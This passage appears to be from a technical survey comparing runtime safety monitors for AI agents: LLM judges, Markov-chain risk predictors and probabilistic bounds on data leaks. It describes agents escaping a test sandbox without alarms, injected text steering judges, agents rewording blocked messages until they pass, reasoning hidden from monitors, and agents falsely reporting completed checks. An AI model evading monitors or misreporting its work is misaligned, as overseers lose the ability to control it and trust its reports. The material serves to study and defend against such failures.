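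### Content and unforeseen hazards

A language model can detect whether an email contains a password and whether the user asked the agent to send it. If a user asks an agent to send a new colleague a temporary password, the four-state chain goes from Clean to Holding to Leaked, just as it would in a theft. The designer could add a state for authorised recipients, but a person or another program would still have to identify them from the user's instructions. He and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses the right tool but exports more patient records than the user's query requires. Only a comparison with the request reveals the error.

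Judges also don't need a list of hazards. If an agent puts a secret in the title of a public calendar event, a capable judge may flag it even if nobody anticipated this route. A Markov monitor with no transition for it will keep reporting the same risk as before. But the Markov monitor won't flag things the designer never meant to prohibit, while a judge asked a broad question about safety may flag almost anything.

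Some failures are hard for either kind of monitor to detect. He et al. describe runs where each step is consistent with the task, but the agent relies on weak evidence, leaves something undone or keeps working after it has finished. Detecting these failures depends on whether the task's completion is visible from outside. For example, an agent that reports having checked a backup may leave a convincing trace even if the backup would not work.

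### Look-ahead and calibration

Prediction is the Markov monitor's natural strength. Judges usually assess the current action, but language models can also make forecasts. The small model that Vasudev and colleagues trained to predict task failure had an AUROC of 0.94, well above any published result for ProbGuard's method on agents. Ferrando suggests that a language model exposed to driving logs could infer from a pedestrian near a crossing that the car will probably brake. A Markov chain could make this prediction only if its designer had included pedestrians in the state.

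Turning a judge's verdict into a probability is harder. An operator can ask the judge to state its confidence, or run it several times and count the votes. In *trajectory-judge*, one monitor took the majority of three verdicts, so the winning share was always either two thirds or one, and thresholds of 0.70 and 0.95 lead to the same decisions. More votes would give finer steps, but the vote share measures how consistently the model answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer every time. An operator who wants to end a run when the risk exceeds 5% can't use such a score directly.

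A Markov monitor's 5% risk estimate at least has a definite meaning, which is that the chain reaches a violation in 5% of runs from the current state. The agent's actual violation rate may differ, as ProbGuard's overestimates in the household tests suggest. Correcting scores against recorded outcomes works for both language-model judges and Markov monitors.

### Delay and expense

At 588 milliseconds per step, the one-step judge adds about five seconds to an average SafetyDrift run, which is tolerable for an office agent. Stronger judges take longer. Those in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* take about 4 seconds per call, compared with 1.19 milliseconds for the classifier. Ferrando warns that calls to language models may take too long for driving or medical robotics, and suggests using smaller distilled models or making predictions in advance.

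A lookup table is faster than a judge, even if a language model has to work out the state at some steps, but building it means paying for agent runs before deployment. For an agent that runs a few dozen times a month, a judge may well be cheaper overall. Probes fall between the two. TACIT needs one pass through a language model but generates no text, and a probe on the agent's own model can use internal values that the model has already computed.

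### Auditing the monitor

When a Markov monitor stops a run, an auditor can retrace the decision from the recorded actions through the abstract state and transition counts to the calculated risk. The same trace and transition table always give the same result. This openness also makes the SafetyDrift reanalysis possible, since anyone can compare the published probabilities with the thresholds and see which runs the monitor would flag.

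A judge's explanation is easier to read but weaker as evidence. The model generates it alongside the verdict, and it may not describe what produced the verdict. If the system samples the judge's answers at random, a second run may give a different one. The judge's behavior can also change, as the agent's can, if a provider updates the underlying model. Ferrando notes that safety standards for cars and aircraft require structured, traceable evidence, which is difficult to supply for such a judge.

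RGE, by He and colleagues, reduces what an auditor has to take on trust. A language model fills in fixed fields for each step, such as whether the action widens the scope of the task, and the rest is arithmetic that an auditor can repeat. A mistake in the fields can still lead to a wrong decision, but the auditor can find the field responsible.

### Exposure to manipulation

Anything a judge reads can influence it. A web page with hidden instructions for the agent may also contain some for the judge, since both read the same text. Even without an attacker, the agent's own claims can influence the judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that judges tended to rate runs as more complete when the agent asserted success than when it admitted failure, regardless of what had happened.

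If the monitor's state depends only on recorded tool calls, the agent's wording can't affect it. When an agent reads a secret and then sends an external email, the monitor registers that sequence however the agent describes the email. This protection is lost if a language model assigns the states. The protection also doesn't help if the harmful action looks ordinary in the log, which is more likely with a capable agent.

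Recent tests by AISI measured how often models escaped a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what they can do, without triggering a monitor that checked their actions but not their reasoning. The models were told to escape. According to 凤凰网, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts in the weakest sandbox succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the 45% excludes the 64% of rounds in which it refused. The monitor caught nearly all attempts that needed the most complex operations. A Markov monitor also sees only actions, so these results are a reason for caution about it too, although it could do better or worse in such a test.

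### When the reasoning stops being visible

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an LLM judge can read it. If the password agent writes that it will send the password to an outside address, the judge has a warning before any tool call. A Markov monitor's estimate stays at 20% because the state is still Holding. LLM-based monitors have therefore so far had access to better evidence about an agent's plans.

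Models' written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence for a monitor. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they rarely manage this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figures for how often models leave content out without being asked.

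Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied the same two abilities at OpenAI. They found that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without written steps, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase control over what the model writes. They call the two measures imperfect proxies but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

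A Markov monitor doesn't use an agent's written reasoning, so it works just as well if the agent stops writing it down, but it can't supply the missing information about what the agent intends. AISI still considers monitoring useful and finds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood, which applies to probes and Markov chains as much as to judges.

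### What each monitor needs in advance

An operator can start using a judge on an agent's first day, with only a prompt and a description of the tools. TS-Guard and TACIT need labelled examples, though these can come from other agents. A Markov monitor needs abstract states and a set of traces from the agent or a similar one. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that their model predicted the next risk level correctly 65.6% of the time after 35 traces, 72.3% after 178 and about 74% after 357. They conclude that roughly 200 traces are enough for a table of five levels. Estimating the probability of a rare violation is harder than predicting the next level, so it needs at least that many traces.

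Model checking also requires a precisely written safety rule. Having a language model translate the operator's wishes into formal logic may not save much work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specifying and checking agents' plans, and reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A language-model judge needs no translation because it takes the rule in ordinary words, but this leaves the model to interpret the rule.

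Whenever the agent gets a new tool, the operator of a language-model judge adds a paragraph to the prompt, while a Markov monitor needs revised states and new traces.

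## Combining classifiers with probabilistic bounds

In a hybrid monitor, a language model or other classifier judges the content of an agent's actions, and a formal layer then computes what the classifier's errors imply. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) describes such a monitor.

It doesn't predict what the agent will do. It holds each proposed tool call and computes an upper bound on the probability that this call violates a policy, given the trace so far and the detectors' error rates. If the bound exceeds the operator's limit, the monitor blocks the call and sends the agent feedback so that it can try something else. (A limit of 0.2 on the risk corresponds to a safety threshold of 0.8.)

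A simpler monitor would first turn each classifier's score into a yes or no, which loses information. Suppose a request to an outside service draws on two messages, and a classifier gives them probabilities of 0.45 and 0.25 of containing confidential data. With a cut-off of 0.5, both messages pass. But the probability that at least one is confidential is about 0.59 if they are independent, and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not.

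### Measured error rates

The calculation needs a probability, or a range of probabilities, for every uncertain fact. To get one for a redaction tool, the operator runs it on N test files with known contents and counts the failures, k. The observed rate k/N may be too low by chance, so the monitor uses the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson confidence interval:

u = F⁻¹(1 − α; k + 1, N − k)

Here F⁻¹ is the inverse cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, and 1 − α is the confidence level. At 95% confidence, u is about 0.164 with 10 failures in 100 tests and about 0.117 with 100 failures in 1,000 tests. For ten such limits to hold together with 95% confidence, each needs a confidence level of 99.5%.

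When a classifier scores individual files, its scores are used as the probabilities that the files are sensitive, so they have to be calibrated. Detectors of personal data can also be inaccurate. On *REDACT* (2026), a benchmark with 51 types of personal data in 25 languages, the best model reached an F1 score of 0.636.

### From commands to a derivation graph

In Solko-Breslin and colleagues' main example, an agent redacts file a, merges the result with file b, copies the merged file, and sends the copy to an outside company. The classifier assigns a probability of 0.9 that file a is sensitive and 0.2 that file b is. The redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

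The policy describes each tool's effect in Datalog, a logic language in which `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
sensitive(redacted) :- sensitive(a), redaction_failed.
sensitive(merged)   :- sensitive(redacted).
sensitive(merged)   :- sensitive(b).
sensitive(outgoing) :- sensitive(merged).
```

The merged file is sensitive if either input is, because its two rules are alternatives. Other rules cover commands that create a new file, which may be clean or sensitive from the start.

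The monitor applies these rules to the agent's commands and records in a derivation graph which facts follow from which. In this example, the graph shows that the outgoing file is sensitive if file b is sensitive, or if file a is sensitive and the redaction failed.

### The worst case over all correlations

If the three uncertain facts are independent, file a is sensitive and its redaction fails with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Combining this with file b gives

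0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272

But the facts may be related. The redaction tool might fail only on a type of data that file a contains, for example. The monitor therefore considers every joint distribution that matches the three known probabilities and takes the one with the highest risk. This is one such distribution:

| Probability | File a sensitive | Redaction fails | File b sensitive | Leak |
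|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 0.2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 0.6 | yes | no | no | no |
| 0.1 | no | no | no | no |

The leak risk is 0.300. It can't be higher, because every leak requires either a failed redaction (0.1) or a sensitive file b (0.2). If the rule is to block any action with a risk of 0.3 or more, the monitor blocks the email, while a monitor that assumes independence lets it through.

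The difference can be far larger when the agent redacts a file twice with the same tool. A tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it again, so the true failure probability may still be 0.1, whereas assuming independence gives 0.01. For the same reason, a second tool or judge doesn't lower the worst-case bound unless the operator knows something about how its errors relate to the first one's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends measuring the overlap directly. If tests showed that two redaction tools failed together on only 2% of files, the operator could treat the pair as one tool with a failure rate of 0.02, plus a margin for sampling error.

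*Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (Wang, Halalingaiah and colleagues, 2025) presents Praline, a tool for probabilistic inference when the correlations between inputs are only partly known. In the paper's invented medical example, a patient with chest pain has a 0.07% probability of heart disease if the inputs are assumed to be independent. Adding one known correlation between two test results raises the probability to between 1.5% and 2.1%.

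### A faster upper bound

The exact calculation is a linear program with one unknown for each combination of true and false facts. The example has six facts and therefore 64 combinations, but 30 facts would have more than a billion.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues avoid this by tracking only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. These are enough to express the rules because any Datalog rule can be split into steps with at most two inputs. The probabilities form a matrix with 28 distinct entries for six facts and 496 for 30. The monitor searches for the matrix with the highest leak risk that agrees with the known rates and the rules. The matrix must also be positive semidefinite, meaning no weighted sum of the facts can have a negative average square. This is a semidefinite program, which standard software solves in polynomial time.

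The faster search never underestimates the maximum leak risk. For any joint distribution that the exact calculation allows, the single and pairwise probabilities form a matrix that meets all the constraints and has the same leak risk. The faster search therefore covers every allowed distribution, along with some matrices that match no distribution, so its maximum is at least as high as the exact one.

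The extra matrices can make the bound too high. Taken literally, the published constraints allow a risk of about 0.498 in the example. They allow a 0.18 probability that file a is sensitive and the redaction fails, although the redaction fails with probability only 0.1. They also allow a negative joint probability. Requiring each joint probability to lie between zero and the smaller of its two single probabilities brings the bound back to 0.300 without affecting the proof. The software probably includes limits like these, since its bounds were nearly exact in the tests.

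### Results on recorded agent runs

The main tests used 197 runs of command-line tasks from Intercode-NL2Bash and 377 agent runs from ATBench, minus those too large for the exact calculation. The Intercode runs didn't share any data, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues added a step that sent out the final file. They generated the classifiers' ranges and the redaction failure rates at random.

An action counted as a violation if its exact worst-case risk was above the limit. "Security" is the share of these violations that a monitor blocked, and "utility" is the share of blocked actions that were violations. The baselines were Praline, a simulation that assumed independence, and a monitor that turned each score into a yes or no. These are the Intercode results:

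| Method | Utility / security at limit 0.2 | At limit 0.5 | At limit 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite program | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Praline | 0.979 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 1.000 | 0.971 / 1.000 |
| Simulation with independence | 1.000 / 0.600 | 1.000 / 0.702 | 1.000 / 0.636 |
| Yes-or-no scores | 0.986 / 0.716 | 1.000 / 0.702 | 0.969 / 0.939 |

On ATBench, the semidefinite program also had perfect scores, except for a utility of 0.983 at the 0.8 limit.

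The perfect security figure follows from the proof, because a bound that is never too low can't miss a violation under this definition. The utility figures are more informative because they show that the bound was rarely too high. None of these figures measure how many real leaks the monitor would stop, since the tests used no real detectors or labelled leaks.

The simulation was also at a disadvantage because it drew each probability at random from its range, while the worst case uses the upper end. When Solko-Breslin and colleagues used the upper end in the simulation too, its security rose from 0.600 to 0.958 at the 0.2 limit and from 0.636 to 0.939 at the 0.8 limit. Much of the simulation's shortfall therefore came from the choice of values, not from assuming independence.

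Assuming independence can also make a monitor too strict. If files tend to be sensitive together, merging them adds less risk than it would if they were independent. In a version of the Intercode test with strongly correlated files, the simulation's utility at the 0.2 limit fell to 0.606, compared with 0.982 for the semidefinite program.

The semidefinite program took 221 milliseconds on average for Intercode and 303 for ATBench, compared with 1,015 and 7,227 for Praline. On six larger problems about leaks from cryptographic software, it was slower, taking 1,927 milliseconds to Praline's 330. A working monitor would also need time to run its detectors.

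All the agent tasks were small, with at most 12 input facts and rules. The bound becomes less useful on longer runs because, as Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge, it can approach 1 even when every input probability is small. For example, if an agent merges 20 files, each with a 5% probability of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%. The risk would be 64% if the files were independent and 5% if they were always sensitive together.

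### When the error rates change

The worst case allows for errors that coincide, but not for higher error rates. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers can't change the tools' error rates because the tools either read only trusted input or are robust to manipulation. They leave testing this assumption to others.

Error rates can change even without an attacker. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) tested detectors of personal data on tidy text and on informal text with typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. A small language model missed 8.3% of 350 items in the tidy text, for which the Clopper–Pearson formula gives an upper limit of about 11% at 95% confidence. The same model missed 21.3% of the items in the informal text, so a monitor using the 11% limit would have underestimated the miss rate there by almost half.

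False alarms can increase in the same way. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from each of two models, but on new kinds of request it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the other's. A detector's error rate can also depend on its earlier decisions. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a guard model's correct decisions can lead it to release restricted items later in the same session.

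Attackers can do more damage because they choose the input. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) found that the miss rates of three prompt-injection detectors ranged from 1% to 97% across kinds of attack, with the thresholds held fixed. Tests can't give an operator a useful upper limit on the miss rate if an attacker decides what the detector reads, so the safe assumption is that the detector always fails. In the file example, setting the redaction failure rate to 100% raises the worst-case leak risk to 100%.

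The assumption is more reasonable if the attacker controls a web page that the agent reads, but not the company's files. The page may cause the agent to send file a to an outsider, but it doesn't change how accurately the classifier classifies that file. This is a good reason to scan the original files and track where their contents go. Scanning the final message is easier to defeat, since a hijacked agent can reword the text first.

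Retries also raise the risk. With a 5% miss rate, an agent that keeps rewording a blocked message has a 40% chance of getting it through within ten independent attempts. Blocking may also lead agents to try other unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly.

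### Looking back and looking ahead

For an agent that has just read a password, the four-state Markov chain gives a 20% probability of an eventual leak. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor assesses a particular message only when the agent proposes to send it. This is early enough to stop an email, but it doesn't protect against a hazard such as a pot left on the stove, where the agent proposes no action to assess.

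| | Bound on the proposed action | Markov prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Needs | Detector error rates, a policy, and a rule for each tool | Abstract states and recorded runs of the agent |
| After a change of language model | Still holds if the tools and detectors behave as before | Needs new probabilities |
| Misses | Later steps, and effects that the tool rules leave out | Content that no detector has checked, and choices unlike those in the recorded runs |

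The tool rules are a serious limitation when agents write and run their own scripts, because nobody can describe a script's effect in advance. The operator could treat a script's output as sensitive whenever the script can read a sensitive file, but the monitor would then block many harmless actions.

The bound can supply a Markov monitor with its starting state. Suppose the monitor can't determine whether the agent's working file contains a password, but the bound limits the probability that it does to 0.30. The leak risk is 0.20 if the file contains a password (Holding) and 0.10 if it doesn't (Clean), so the overall risk is at most 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.13. Junges and colleagues use the same weighting of hidden states by their future risk. It assumes that future risk depends only on the true state.

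A prediction can also be an input to the bound. Suppose the agent wants to save that file in a folder from which it sometimes emails documents, and the probability that it will email the file is at most 0.20. Multiplying this by the probability that the file contains passwords gives a leak risk of at most 0.06, but only if the two are independent, and the agent may be more likely to email files that contain passwords. Whatever the correlation, the risk is at most 0.20, the smaller of the two probabilities.

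Researchers on autonomous vehicles have included detector errors in forward-looking models. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) turns a classifier's confusion matrix, which counts how often it mistakes one class for another, into a Markov chain for a model checker. In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead use ranges for the error rates, in an interval Markov model of a car with automatic braking. They prove that, with high probability, the model doesn't overstate the car's safety. The proof also requires a reliable model of how the car moves, which physics provides, but there is no equivalent model for an agent's next choice.

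### Simpler combinations

Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor is a simpler hybrid. A language model labels 15% of the agent's steps, and the Markov chain treats those labels as certain. If 5% of the labels were wrong, about 6% of average-length runs would contain at least one mislabelled step. Because the recorded data exposure never decreases, a single false "credentials" label would affect the risk estimate for the rest of the run.

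*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) also combines language models with logic. It extracts rules from policy documents, decides whether each condition is true or false, and computes a probability from learned weights for the rules. It detected 90.1% of rule violations, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. But the probability isn't a bound on the risk, because it doesn't account for the chance that the system misjudged a condition.

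Anyone designing a hybrid must decide which conditions a fixed check can handle and which need a judge. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can compare the dates, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material. Rhodes asked four language models to sort 832 conditions in this way. On the rules for a working AI agent, the models tended to make the same mistake of treating matters of judgement as simple checks. When all four agreed that a fixed check would do, they were right only 83% of the time, measured against labels from a language model. Multiplying their individual error rates would have made unanimous agreement look much more reliable than it was.
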